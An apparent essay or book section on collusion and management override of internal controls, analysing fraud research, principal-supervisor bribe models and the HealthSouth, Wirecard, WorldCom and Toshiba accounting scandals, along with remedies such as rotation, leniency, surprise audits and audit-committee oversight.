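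*Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, Sweeney and colleagues, 2018) reports similar stories from interviews with 13 former senior finance executives whom American courts had convicted of accounting fraud. The executives typically described moving into fraud in small steps. Some followed what their peers seemed to accept, while others complied with a superior or identified strongly with a close group. Several had trouble saying when they first crossed the line, and three still denied that they had. The executives had had years to think about their convictions, and a gradual slide is more comfortable to recount than a decision to commit fraud. Their accounts do fit the arithmetic, though, because asking a colleague to join in a small step is much safer than asking for a large one.

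The partners then have to divide the gains without an enforceable contract. Paying per delivery helps, because either partner can stop if the other cheats. They also have to disguise the payments, perhaps as a consulting fee to the clerk's cousin, who will want a share. In a large accounting fraud there may be no payments to disguise, because salaries, bonuses and a higher share price already reward the participants.

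Colluding partners find it easiest to stay silent when exposure would hurt them both. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review research on human collusion and report that it is easier among a few parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe one another, and that it lasts when members can detect and punish cheating within the group. Much of that research concerns companies that fix prices, but the conditions that make collusion easier can also hold between a warehouse clerk and a regular supplier, who meet every week and can count the same boxes.

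Support, as well as fear, can hold partners together. For *Strain, coping and sustained fraud offending*, Andon and Free (2020) interviewed 42 people convicted of serious workplace fraud in Australia. All described strain, such as guilt or fear of being caught. Because they could hardly discuss it with anyone else, some relied on their accomplices for support. One, who was ill at the time, let a partner make all the decisions.

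### What an honest report has to be worth

The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this bargain in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. Suppose the agent runs a factory and knows whether conditions this year are easy or hard. The principal pays more when conditions are hard, so in an easy year the agent would like to claim they are hard and collect the extra pay for less effort.

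In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are easy, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. If the supervisor reports it, the agent loses the extra pay, so the agent will offer up to that amount for silence. The supervisor reports the proof only if the reward for reporting is at least as large as the agent's best bribe.

Say the agent stands to gain $100,000. Hiding a bribe is costly, and if 80% of its value survives, the most the supervisor can get from it is $80,000. The owner must therefore offer at least $80,000 for the report. Now add a 10% chance that an outside auditor examines the year's work, always discovers any bribe, and has the supervisor fined $300,000. The expected fine is $30,000, which lowers the necessary reward to $50,000. In general, the reward must be at least

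*kS − pF*

where *S* is the agent's stake, *k* is the share of a bribe's value that survives concealment, *p* is the chance of an outside audit, and *F* is the supervisor's fine.

It matters who pays the fine, and for what.

| Arrangement | Most the agent would pay | Value of taking the bribe, after any expected fine | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside audit | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
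| 10% audit; supervisor fined $300,000 for the bribe | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% audit; agent fined $300,000 for the bribe | $70,000 | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| 10% audit; each fined $300,000 for the bribe | $70,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| No outside audit; agent fined $50,000 whenever the supervisor reports | $150,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The last row is surprising. When the owner punishes the agent more harshly for what the supervisor finds, the supervisor's silence is worth more to the agent, who then offers a larger bribe. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) derive this effect and conclude that maximum deterrence isn't desirable, even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free.

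Their model has an internal auditor, who costs nothing extra but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may send in the external auditor at random, probably because random audits let the owner offer the supervisor a smaller reward. In the invented example, if the supervisor finds something to report one year in twenty, an $80,000 reward costs the owner $4,000 a year on average, and a $50,000 reward costs $2,500. Auditing a tenth of the years in which the supervisor reports nothing therefore saves the owner $1,500 a year in rewards, which is worthwhile if each audit costs less than about $15,800. The assumption that outsiders never collude simplifies the mathematics, but Wirecard's history makes it hard to accept for outsiders in general.

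The 80% figure is also a simplification, because it follows Tirole's later model, from 1992, which takes the cost of concealment as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives such costs from the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that they vary with the size of the stake. This dislike of risk also makes the reward expensive for the owner, because supervisors whose pay depends on what they find will want higher average pay in return.

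Most organisations don't pay auditors for each discovery, and they have some reason not to. Real supervisors may be able to forge evidence, and an $80,000 reward would strongly tempt them to. Many would also refuse a bribe without any reward. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that an owner who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both. If one auditor in ten would take the bribe, tolerating it costs an average of $10,000 each time there is something to report, while rewarding every auditor costs $80,000. But Kofman and Lawarree also include the harm done when managers behave worse because they know some auditors would take a bribe, and this comparison leaves that out.

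The bribe can also come before the supervisor has anything to report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) also consider an agent who pays the supervisor not to look. They find that the owner can ignore this kind of bribe if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise, the owner will find the collusion hard to investigate, because a clerk whom the supplier pays not to open pallets looks just like one who is too busy to open them.

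Economic theory also gives a reason to limit the number of checks. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* models an internal control that reduces the losses from employees' bad behaviour but creates a new opportunity to collude. When collusion is easy, the control can raise expected output but leave the owner and employees with less in total.

### Bonds that money doesn't explain

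In these models, people collude when it benefits them. Free and Murphy (2015), in *The Ties that Bind*, interviewed 37 people convicted of frauds that two or more people committed together, including false financial statements, insider trading, credit card fraud, money laundering and theft of assets. They sorted the cases by who mainly benefited and what attached the members to the group, and identified three types of bond.

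In an individual-serving functional bond, people cooperate because each is useful to the other and they want the proceeds for themselves. The clerk and the laptop supplier have this bond, and Tirole's arithmetic fits them well. In an organisation-serving functional bond, people also cooperate for practical reasons, but mainly to benefit their employer. An affective bond rests on feeling, such as friendship or family loyalty, and someone may join because of who is asking.

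A reward for honest reporting will probably affect these people differently. A clerk who takes bribes for the money might report the fraud if the owner offers a larger sum. An accountant who believes that a false entry will save the company may see reporting it as a betrayal, whatever the reward. Free and Murphy's sample contains only people who joined a fraud and were convicted, so it can't show how many people refused to join, or how common each bond is among undiscovered frauds.

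### HealthSouth: a department that kept its entries small

HealthSouth was the largest American provider of outpatient surgery, diagnostic and rehabilitative care. In 2003 the SEC sued the company and its chief executive, Richard Scrushy. According to the complaint, senior officers showed Scrushy each quarter how actual earnings compared with Wall Street's expectations. If earnings fell short, he told managers to "fix it", and the senior accounting staff met to decide which false entries would fill the gap. By 1997 attendees called these "family meetings".

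Falsifying the accounts took several kinds of knowledge. HealthSouth reported revenue after deducting an estimate of the discounts insurers would take, so the accountants could raise reported revenue by lowering the estimate. Every entry in the books needs a counterpart, so they also had to invent items on the balance sheet, often equipment and other fixed assets at the company's clinics. They knew that the outside auditors, Ernst & Young, questioned additions to a clinic's assets only above a certain size, so they kept the false additions below it.

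Later accounts put that threshold at $5,000. Hiding $100 million in entries smaller than that takes more than 20,000 of them, which HealthSouth could spread across well over a thousand sites. A chief executive couldn't do this alone, because somebody had to pick the accounts and keep records of thousands of assets that didn't exist, and a chief financial officer had to sign the results.

HealthSouth promoted some of the people it needed. According to the SEC complaint against the accounting staff, one employee joined in 1993 to handle fixed assets and became an assistant vice president in 1999 and a vice president in 2001. Another joined as a staff accountant in 1995 and was an assistant vice president by 2000. Able accountants also get promoted, so the dates don't show that HealthSouth was rewarding silence, but each promotion gave these employees more to lose. Former finance chiefs later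 testified that they knew the entries were wrong and that most of them felt unable to speak up or even leave. One said that Scrushy managed largely through fear.

Michael Vines, a fixed-assets bookkeeper in the department, did not go along. He became suspicious of the many entries just under $5,000, left the company, and wrote to its auditor, Ernst & Young, about them. The auditors asked HealthSouth and accepted its explanation, so the answer came from the people under suspicion, as it had with Kerviel's 74 alerts at Société Générale. Vines told his story in public only after the fraud had collapsed, including as a witness at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

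The SEC's *Richard M. Scrushy* reports that the company overstated revenue by more than $2.6 billion between the second quarter of 1996 and the third quarter of 2002. All five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty to crimes. A jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 charges in 2005, and he later settled the SEC's case with a judgment of $81 million.

If the SEC was right about Scrushy, this was override as well as collusion. But the accounting staff's part in it shows a weakness in judging controls by how many people must collude to defeat them. The dozen people needed to defeat HealthSouth's checks worked in one department, had the same boss and depended on the same share price, and the scheme lasted more than six years. A reviewer in 1996 might have been wrongly reassured by their number. Another accountant in that department would have added less protection than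 one person outside it.

### Wirecard: outsiders who vouched for the money

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, entered the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. In countries where it had no licence, it said it passed merchants on to partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly processed the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. They supposedly paid it into escrow accounts rather than directly to Wirecard, and a trustee held it as security in case merchants had to refund their customers.

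Under this arrangement, outsiders held most of the evidence. An auditor would ask a partner firm to confirm the sales and the trustee, at that time a small company in Singapore, to confirm the cash. The Financial Times reported that for three years the auditor, EY (formerly Ernst & Young), relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and did not check with the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the money. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged the trustee's director with falsifying letters that confirmed the balances.

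The newspaper had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts for years, and in October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. The Singapore trustee soon dropped out. Wirecard said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines, with a lawyer in Manila as the new trustee. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partner firms was real.

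In June 2020 both Philippine banks told EY that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the balance confirmations were false. Each bank said a junior employee appeared to have been involved in the paperwork. The missing sum was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. On 22 June the company said the money probably didn't exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

Chief operating officer Jan Marsalek, who oversaw the Asian business, fled. Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run the Dubai subsidiary, confessed and became the prosecution's main witness. Chief executive Markus Braun went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and has denied the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that others diverted the money without his knowledge.

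EY's check involved separate companies in other countries, which made it look stronger than any of HealthSouth's, but Wirecard had chosen those companies. People inside Wirecard needed only the trustee's help to defeat a check that relied on the trustee's letter. If EY had written to a bank's head office instead, they would have needed someone there who could answer the bank's mail, and apparently they had nobody. EY could have sent that inquiry years earlier at almost no cost. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

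### Rotation and compulsory leave

If the supplier needs eighteen months to get from one missing laptop to ten, a company can interrupt the scheme by moving its warehouse clerks every year, so that the supplier has to start again with a new clerk. Government agencies rotate staff for a related reason, according to Idowu and colleagues: overseers who deal with the same industry for a long time may come to think like the people in it.

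Rotation should work best against the functional bond between a clerk and a supplier, because a clerk who is moved can no longer provide the signature the supplier was paying for. A friendship survives a transfer, which might even put one of the friends in a more useful position. At HealthSouth, where the false entries served the company, rotating staff within the accounting department would probably have brought more people into the family meetings. A replacement from outside the department would have been a greater threat to the fraud. The change of trustee at Wirecard had one of the effects of rotation, though it wasn't a control. Somebody had to produce a new set of false confirmations from banks that had never vouched for the company before.

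Rotating staff to prevent collusion can sacrifice expertise and trust. A clerk with three years on the loading dock knows which supplier's pallets tend to run short, and a new clerk doesn't. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* argues that the same long relationships can sustain both good work and kickbacks, and that an owner may do better to delegate to a supervisor whose promises people believe, even at the risk of some collusion. For example, a supplier who expects the buyer to be there next year may repair a faulty delivery on a Sunday without arguing about the contract. Moving the buyer may end both the kickbacks and this kind of help. It therefore makes sense to rotate the people who count deliveries and release payments more often than those whose work depends on knowing the supplier.

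Compulsory leave removes an employee for only a fortnight, so the employer keeps their expertise. Andon and Free's interviews with Australian offenders give some support for it. The offenders feared discovery, so they avoided time off and kept others away from their information, and they often worked long hours so they could be alone. Many were surprised that colleagues and managers hadn't noticed the change in them.

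Leave is a much less effective control when an employee has an accomplice. If a warehouse clerk and a supplier are colluding on short deliveries, the supplier can send full loads while the clerk is on holiday and resume the fraud afterwards. At HealthSouth, a dozen colleagues could cover for any one accountant. A company can send likely partners on leave in the same fortnight and give their work to someone from another department, but in a team of four this removes half the people who understand the process. Managers should also be slow to accuse employees who resist taking leave, because most people who skip their holidays are busy or worried about their jobs.

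### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programs give conspirators a reason to break their silence. Competition authorities promise immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses and heavy penalties to the rest, which creates what Idowu and colleagues call a "race to confess". In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion. MAN would have been fined about €1.2 billion but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

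The effect depends on how much the partners trust each other. Suppose two employees have split $100,000, and each faces a 10% chance of discovery. Anyone caught returns their $50,000 and pays a $300,000 penalty, while the first to confess returns the $50,000 but pays no penalty. If both stay silent, each gains an average of $15,000 (a 90% chance of keeping $50,000, less a 10% chance of losing $300,000). So two partners who trust each other completely will ignore the offer. But a partner who thinks the other is more than about 5% likely to confess does better by confessing first.

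An employer can't offer as much as a competition authority. It can promise not to sue or dismiss someone, but prosecutors and judges decide on prison. Weston Smith, a former HealthSouth finance chief, went to the authorities in March 2003, before the others, and still received 27 months. Aaron Beam, who had retired in 1997 and hadn't come forward, received three months. Judges had other differences between the two to consider, but an accountant deciding whether to confess would notice that the man who came forward got the longer sentence. By contrast, five of the 13 executives in the study by Suh and colleagues made plea deals as cooperating witnesses and avoided jail.

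Leniency can also be unjust. The person who planned the fraud usually has the best evidence and the best lawyer, and may confess first, leaving the subordinates they recruited to be punished. A company could exclude ringleaders from leniency, but then the person who knows most has no reason to talk. A promise of immunity may also make people a little more willing to join a fraud, knowing there is a way out.

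Rewarding accusations also harms trust among honest staff, who may share less and document everything if they know a colleague can gain by accusing them. This is a reason to give leniency for admitting one's own conduct, and to require evidence that only a participant could have. People like Vines, who have nothing to confess, can then use a separate confidential channel.

### Surprise checks

Conspirators can prepare for a check if they know what it will cover, as HealthSouth's accountants did by keeping false entries in the clinics' assets below $5,000. An auditor who examined only larger entries would miss them all. If one in a hundred of the smaller entries was false, an auditor who picked 100 of them at random would have about a 63% chance of including at least one false entry. The auditor would then have to go to the clinic and ask to see the machine listed in the entry, because the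 department that invented the machine could also supply an invoice for it.

Wirecard's auditors already knew which balances mattered, but they could have made their checks less predictable by changing whom they asked to confirm them. An auditor can look up the bank's head office independently, write to it directly, and have the reply sent straight back. Anyone who has arranged a false answer from one source then has to corrupt another at short notice.

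Unannounced checks take up the time of people who know the work, and the checkers may not know it as well. A visiting auditor can't judge every piece of medical equipment, and a stock count may stop deliveries for a morning. Staff may also resent being checked, particularly if they have counted pallets honestly for ten years. Drawing the dates and names by lot makes it easier to explain that nobody is under suspicion. The draw has to include senior people's transactions, and whoever runs it has to keep the result from them so that a finance director, for example, can't prepare the paperwork in advance.

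## How those in charge override controls

A finance director who wants a false invoice paid can order the payables clerk to pay it. A supplier who wants the warehouse clerk to sign for missing laptops has no such authority, and so has to find out whether the clerk is willing and then share the money.

Suppose the payables clerk's job is worth $50,000. The clerk sees a 50% chance of losing it for refusing the director's order, and a 10% chance of losing it for obeying, because the payment might later come to light. The expected loss is $25,000 for refusing and $5,000 for obeying, so the clerk may well obey even without a share of the money. An order is also safer for the director than a bribe, because the director can call it an authorised exception, which leaves a clerk who wants to complain with little to report.

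Authority therefore reduces the minimum number of people who must collude to defeat a control. A clerk who pays in good faith isn't one of them, and one who doubts the director's explanation but pays anyway adds almost no protection. A reviewer should count a subordinate as an obstacle only if that person could refuse without losing the job and the refusal would stop the payment.

### Three ways to change the accounts

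In 2016, an AICPA task force revised the institute's 2005 guidance on management override. Staff at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water utility, reprinted the new text in the *Audit Committee Package* (2017) they compiled for its board. The task force describes three methods of override.

The first way to override controls is to record events that never happened, or to record real ones in the wrong period. Software creates most journal entries (the lines that move amounts between accounts) from orders and invoices, but accountants can also type them in, and a typed entry bypasses the three-way match. A finance director short of the year's target can have someone enter a fictitious $300,000 sale, or record a January sale in December. According to *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, an article on the 2005 edition, fictitious entries are among the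 most common forms of override, and the chief financial officer and the controller (the head accountant) usually plan them.

Managers can also bias an estimate. Suppose customers owe a company $2 million and the company expects 5% of that to go unpaid. If the finance director lowers the estimate to 2%, profit rises by $60,000. No document is false, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong until the customers fail to pay.

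The third method uses large or unusual transactions. On 30 December the company sells an old warehouse to a friend of the director for $500,000 more than its book value, and privately promises to buy it back in February. The sale has a contract and a payment, so it will pass a check that only compares documents. To catch it, a reviewer has to ask why either side would want the deal.

The task force mentions many legitimate ways to meet a target, such as cutting prices, delaying new hires and holding back orders to save on overtime. These change what the company does, whereas override misreports it. For example, managers can decide to postpone repairs from December to January, but if the repairs are done in December, recording them in January is a false entry. The task force admits that legitimate choices are harder to tell from override in estimates, where the accounting depends on what managers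 say they expect.

### WorldCom: $3.5 billion of costs that became assets

WorldCom was an American telecommunications company that its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had built up through acquisitions. It first used biased estimates and, when those ran out, made false entries. After the fraud came to light in 2002, the board asked three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. The directors could not interview Ebbers, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, the controller David Myers, or the head of General Accounting, Buford Yates, so their account of these four relies on emails, voicemails and other people's recollections.

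WorldCom's largest expense was "line costs", mostly what it paid other companies to carry its calls and data. It told investors that these came to about 42% of revenue, when they typically exceeded 50%. In 1999 and 2000 the finance department hid the difference by drawing on accruals, which are amounts a company sets aside for bills it hasn't yet paid. When a bill turns out smaller than expected, accountants may release the excess, which reduces reported costs. WorldCom improperly released about $3.3 billion, often without checking whether there was any excess. The only support for one release of $239 million was a Post-it note with the number written on it.

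WorldCom had no large accruals left by the end of 2000. In July 2000, an accountant had suggested treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset, but Myers and Yates rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Recording a cost as an asset spreads it over several years. If a company spends $100 million on line rental and records it as an expense, this year's profit falls by $100 million. If the company records it as an asset that will last ten years, this year's profit falls by only $10 million. That treatment is appropriate for a cable the company owns, but rent for a line it has already used is an expense.

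On 17 April 2001 the managers responsible for line costs reported that they couldn't come close to the target. Nine days later WorldCom announced that line costs were 42% of revenue. On Sullivan's orders, staff had moved $544 million of line costs into asset accounts, and they made similar entries in each of the next four quarters.

| Quarter | Amount moved | Who entered it | Pre-tax result reported | Result without the entry |
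|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $544 million | A manager in General Accounting | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Q2 2001 | $560 million | Betty Vinson, General Accounting | $159 million profit | $401 million loss |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | General Accounting, through Vinson | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Q4 2001 | $841 million | Vinson | $401 million profit | $440 million loss |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | Vinson | $240 million profit | $578 million loss |

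Sullivan also needed help from other departments. The Property Accounting group had to add assets to its records to match the entries. For the first quarter, it created ten assets worth exactly $54.4 million each, plus a small remainder, and labelled them "SS Capacity", after Scott Sullivan. The Capital Reporting group had to spread the invented spending across WorldCom's lines of business.

Many of these people knew or suspected that the entries were wrong. When Beresford and colleagues asked them why they hadn't spoken up, they often said they had nobody independent to tell. Many were probably afraid of losing their jobs, because WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. The head of Capital Reporting feared for his immigration status. Others trusted Sullivan, whom CFO Magazine had called a "whiz kid", and assumed he had found a legitimate method.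 Staff who saw their own accruals disappear heard that the company as a whole had set aside enough, and they couldn't check this because each group saw only its own figures.

Money explains much less. In late 2000 Sullivan gave seven managers $20,000 each out of a $10 million bonus, and the managers said he asked for nothing in return. Vinson and the heads of Property Accounting and Capital Reporting weren't among the seven.

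A few people refused. In April 2000 Timothy Schneberger, who managed international fixed costs, would not book a $370 million release or give Yates the account number. Yates reportedly told him the request came from "the Lord Emperor, God Himself, Scott". Vinson got the number from a junior analyst, and General Accounting made the entry. Two years later Vinson's colleague Troy Normand refused to ask his staff to make the last of the five line-cost entries, and the head of Property Accounting refused to make it, so Vinson did. General Accounting could post hundreds of millions of dollars on an emailed or spoken instruction, so Sullivan needed only one person willing to make the entry.

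Sullivan's department also controlled what the auditors saw. In July 2001 Myers had the internal auditors locked out of the part of the accounting system that showed head-office adjustments. Staff repeatedly refused to let the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, into the general ledger, which contains every entry. When Andersen planned to test the account holding the first two line-cost entries, Property Accounting moved the entries elsewhere. A finance manager in Britain told Andersen's local office about a $33.6 million release he couldn't support, but Andersen's American team accepted senior managers' explanation.

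### How the internal auditors found it

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, when a chart of capital spending showed $2.3 billion under "Corporate", about a third of the total. One of them asked what it was, and a revised chart soon appeared with most of the amount gone. The auditors were reviewing operations rather than accounts, and they reported mainly to Sullivan.

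Ebbers resigned in April 2002. The following month Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, moved up a second review of capital spending. On 29 May the head of Capital Reporting told Cooper's team that part of a discrepancy was "prepaid capacity", a term they hadn't heard before. Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, got into the journal entry system and quickly found the prepaid capacity entries because they were huge, round amounts. An operations manager who had gained access for an unrelated project also found them within minutes, and neither man needed unusual skill once he could see the ledger.

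Myers sent Cooper two emails questioning whether the audit was worth doing. Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter, because he planned to "clean up" some items in a restructuring. That would have let him write off the false assets among many others before anyone looked at them. Cooper carried on, and on 17 June she and a colleague went to see Vinson, who sent them to Yates or Myers. Yates said he did not know what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he wouldn't create any.

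By then Cooper had also told Max Bobbitt, a director, and KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait a few days before informing the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. WorldCom fired Sullivan, disclosed the entries on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy within a month.

Sullivan told Bobbitt that Ebbers had known roughly how much they were moving. Beresford and colleagues had no direct evidence of this in 2003. Sullivan later pleaded guilty and testified against Ebbers, and a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

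### Toshiba: a target in place of an order

Sullivan told people which entries to make, but presidents of Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and nuclear company, could get false accounts by demanding a profit. Glass Lewis' *What, if anything, does Toshiba's accounting scandal tell us about the current state of Japanese corporate governance?* describes monthly meetings at which successive presidents pressed division heads to meet a target called the "Challenge", even when little of the quarter remained. The committee that investigated the company in 2015 found that the divisions could often comply only by overstating profit.

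Suppose a president tells a division on 27 September to find another ¥10 billion of profit by the 30th. The division can't make and sell that much in three days, so it can only meet the target by changing its accounts, even if the president never mentions accounting. *Impact of Toshiba's Fraudulent Accounting* reports that Toshiba's divisions recorded future profits early and pushed losses into later years. The committee put the overstatement at ¥151.8 billion, about $1.2 billion, according to Ritsuko Ando of Reuters. Toshiba then cut its pre-tax income for April 2008 to December 2014 by ¥224.8 billion, according to *Corporate Governance*, a Nippon.com article.

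Whether this was override depends on what the presidents knew. JURIST's *The Toshiba Corporate Governance Scandal* (2015) reports that former top managers admitted applying pressure but denied intending or knowing about manipulation. But according to Ando, the investigators found that President Hisao Tanaka and his predecessor Norio Sasaki knew that profits were overstated. FPCJ's *Toshiba Accounting Scandal* (2015), from a Japanese press centre, goes further and says the investigation revealed direct orders. Toshiba may therefore have been more like WorldCom than its presidents claimed. Even if their account is true, a president who hears that a division has met an impossible target has good reason to ask how, and one who avoids asking still gets the false profit.

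Toshiba's division heads had much the same reasons to comply as WorldCom's accountants. IndustryWeek's *Toshiba Scandal Exposes Japan Inc.'s Governance Flaws* (2015) points to lifetime employment in exchange for complete loyalty. To detect the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the targets with what the divisions could plausibly earn in the time left. A chart of who could approve transactions, make payments and record entries would not have revealed it, because the presidents didn't need access to the accounts.

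### Why finance chiefs join in

A chief financial officer (CFO) is supposed to stop a chief executive from misstating the accounts, but the SEC named the CFO in 65% of the American accounting fraud cases from 1998 to 2007. In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2011) tested whether CFOs join for the money or under pressure. They studied manipulations that came to light between 1982 and 2005, comparing each company with a similar one that the SEC had not accused.

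Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) summarize a study that measured how much the wealth of finance chiefs and chief executives depended on their company's share price. If finance chiefs manipulated accounts to profit from their own shares, those at the manipulating companies should have had more at stake than finance chiefs elsewhere. They didn't, but the chief executives at those companies did have more at stake than their counterparts, and they also had more power within their companies. They add that finance chiefs had left the manipulating companies more often in the three years before the manipulation began, as one would expect if those who refused to take part lost their jobs. The SEC was also more likely to describe the chief executive than the finance chief as having orchestrated the scheme.

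Each finding has another possible explanation. Finance chiefs may leave a struggling company by choice, and struggling companies have more reason to manipulate their accounts. Some of the SEC's evidence may come from finance chiefs who cooperated with prosecutors and had reason to blame the boss. Feng and colleagues also assume that the finance chief knew about the manipulation, yet 35% to 40% of the SEC releases in two studies that Brazel (2020) cites don't name the finance chief. Feng and colleagues expect such cases to add noise to their results but not bias them.

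Personal gain can also come from promotion. *CFO promotion-based incentives and earnings management* finds that, before the 2002 reforms, accounting misconduct was more common where the chief executive earned much more than the finance chief. The study treats this pay gap as a measure of how much the finance chief hopes to gain from promotion, though it could equally be a sign of a dominant chief executive. Florackis and Sainani (2020) describe a survey that supports the second explanation. In it, finance chiefs said that pressure from the chief executive to comply and obey affected their reporting decisions.

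WorldCom fits both explanations. Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his shares, and the board approved more than $400 million in company loans and guarantees so that he wouldn't have to sell them. When Bobbitt asked Sullivan whether Ebbers had pressured him, Sullivan said that Ebbers "could put pressure on you indirectly". But Sullivan also had his $10 million bonus, and he gave most of the orders.

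On balance, the evidence suggests that pressure is the more common reason, so changing how a company pays its finance chief won't help much if the chief executive can still dismiss them. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the board or its audit committee a larger role in evaluating, hiring and keeping the finance chief. In Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, one of the researchers says that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee, but that this is difficult in practice.

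### What an audit committee can do

The AICPA task force recommends six actions for audit committees. Several rely on information from the managers the committee is supposed to check.

| Action | What the committee needs | Do managers control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay sceptical | Willingness to set aside its trust in managers | No, but a sceptic still needs facts to question |
| Understand the business | Budgets, estimates, performance figures | Mostly |
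| Brainstorm about possible frauds | Hotline reports, auditors' risk assessments, cases from elsewhere | Partly |
| Use the code of conduct to judge the culture | Staff surveys, comments from customers and suppliers | Often, because managers usually run the surveys |
| Support a strong whistleblower program | Complaints about senior managers | Yes, if they can read the complaints first |
| Build a wide network of informants | Talks with auditors, the pay committee and key staff | Partly, depending on who can dismiss the informants |

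The board's understanding of the business is the control most exposed to management override. WorldCom's directors received detailed presentations, but Beresford and colleagues found nothing in them that should have alerted the board to the fraud, because the false entries were meant to keep line costs looking normal. The audit committee met for only three to five hours a year, and a more attentive board might have noticed that reported capital spending was falling by far less than the company had actually cut it.

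The task force's most useful advice is on how the committee can bypass senior managers. Complaints about them should go to the committee automatically, before anyone else in the company can filter them. The committee should make the final decision on dismissing senior internal auditors, and should see the head of internal audit alone at every meeting. It should also get to know managers one or two levels below the top, who are the most likely to know about an override.

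At WorldCom, the heads of Capital Reporting and Property Accounting said much less than they knew when Cooper's team asked them about prepaid capacity. A friendly chat with a director might not have drawn out more. Making a confidential complaint takes less courage. At Toshiba, the first warning came in anonymous tips to Japan's accounting watchdog, according to The Week's *Toshiba engulfed by £780m accounting scandal*.

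The task force doesn't claim that its advice will stop a determined chief executive, and it offers little evidence on how well the six actions work, though it cites surveys in which staff tips exposed more than 40% of frauds. Those surveys cover fraud by people of every rank, and staff may be slower to report a chief executive than a colleague.

### Telling an exception from an override

Since a manager's purpose is hard to observe, a reviewer can ask three questions about how the decision was made.

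1. Who approved it? In an authorised exception, someone other than the person who wanted it agrees, and that person doesn't work for them.
2. Who recorded it? The record should date from the time of the decision, give the reason, and sit where the person who wanted the exception can't alter it.
3. Who could refuse? The person carrying it out must be able to say no without being punished, and the refusal must hold until someone independent decides.

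WorldCom's controls over accounting entries failed in three ways. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, approved entries that he wanted made. The company recorded the amounts as "prepaid capacity" without a supporting calculation, and when the board asked for a justification in June 2002, Sullivan wrote two pages of business reasons with no figures to support the amounts. Employees could refuse to make an entry, but someone else then made it.

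The third question is probably the most revealing, because approvals and records are easier to fake than a subordinate's freedom to refuse. A reviewer can ask for the last few requests that staff turned down and check what happened next. If nobody can remember one, either the managers are unusually careful or the staff don't think they are allowed to say no. The question also applies to targets, which may leave no approval or record to examine. The investigators at Toshiba criticised a culture in which operational managers "couldn't refuse" the targets known as the Challenge.

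The test can be wrong. A director who lies to an independent approver will pass it, and an honest manager who acts alone at midnight will fail it. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate, and the manager should have to explain the decision to someone independent within a day or two.

### Why keep the power at all

Removing every power to override would also be a mistake. Controls can be faulty, and if the payment software wrongly flags the monthly payroll as fraud, somebody has to be able to release it. Unforeseen emergencies also arise, such as the flood that sent the laptops to a branch office. If the rules allow no exceptions, staff will probably find unofficial ways round them, perhaps by sharing passwords, and those leave a worse record than an official override.

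The size of an override power matters more than whether it exists. Suppose a finance director's power to release emergency payments saves the company $40,000 a year on average, and there is a 1% chance each year that the director abuses it. If the director can release up to $60,000, the expected loss is $600 a year, and the power is well worth having. If the director can release $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, which is more than the power saves. A company can limit the loss and keep most of the benefit by capping the amount and making the permission expire.

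The power to override controls should also depend on the event, never on who wants to use it. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override* (2026) warns public bodies about officials who have "too many important things to do" to follow the controls, and advises that the rules should apply to every official, department head and employee. If the rules take too much of an official's time, the governing body can simplify them for everyone.

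## How deadlines and targets wear checks down

A warehouse clerk who has no time to count laptops may stop counting them without an order from the finance director or a bribe from a supplier. This kind of control erosion makes collusion unnecessary, because once the clerk stops opening pallets, a supplier can send short deliveries without the clerk's help.

### How the short version becomes normal

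Suppose nine pallets arrive together on the last day of the quarter, and the clerk has time to count only three. Nothing goes wrong, and next quarter the clerk counts three again. A new colleague learns that three is the usual number. A year later, the clerk signs all nine receiving notes without counting any pallets. The finance department sees the same nine signatures as before, so it can't tell from them that the counting has stopped.

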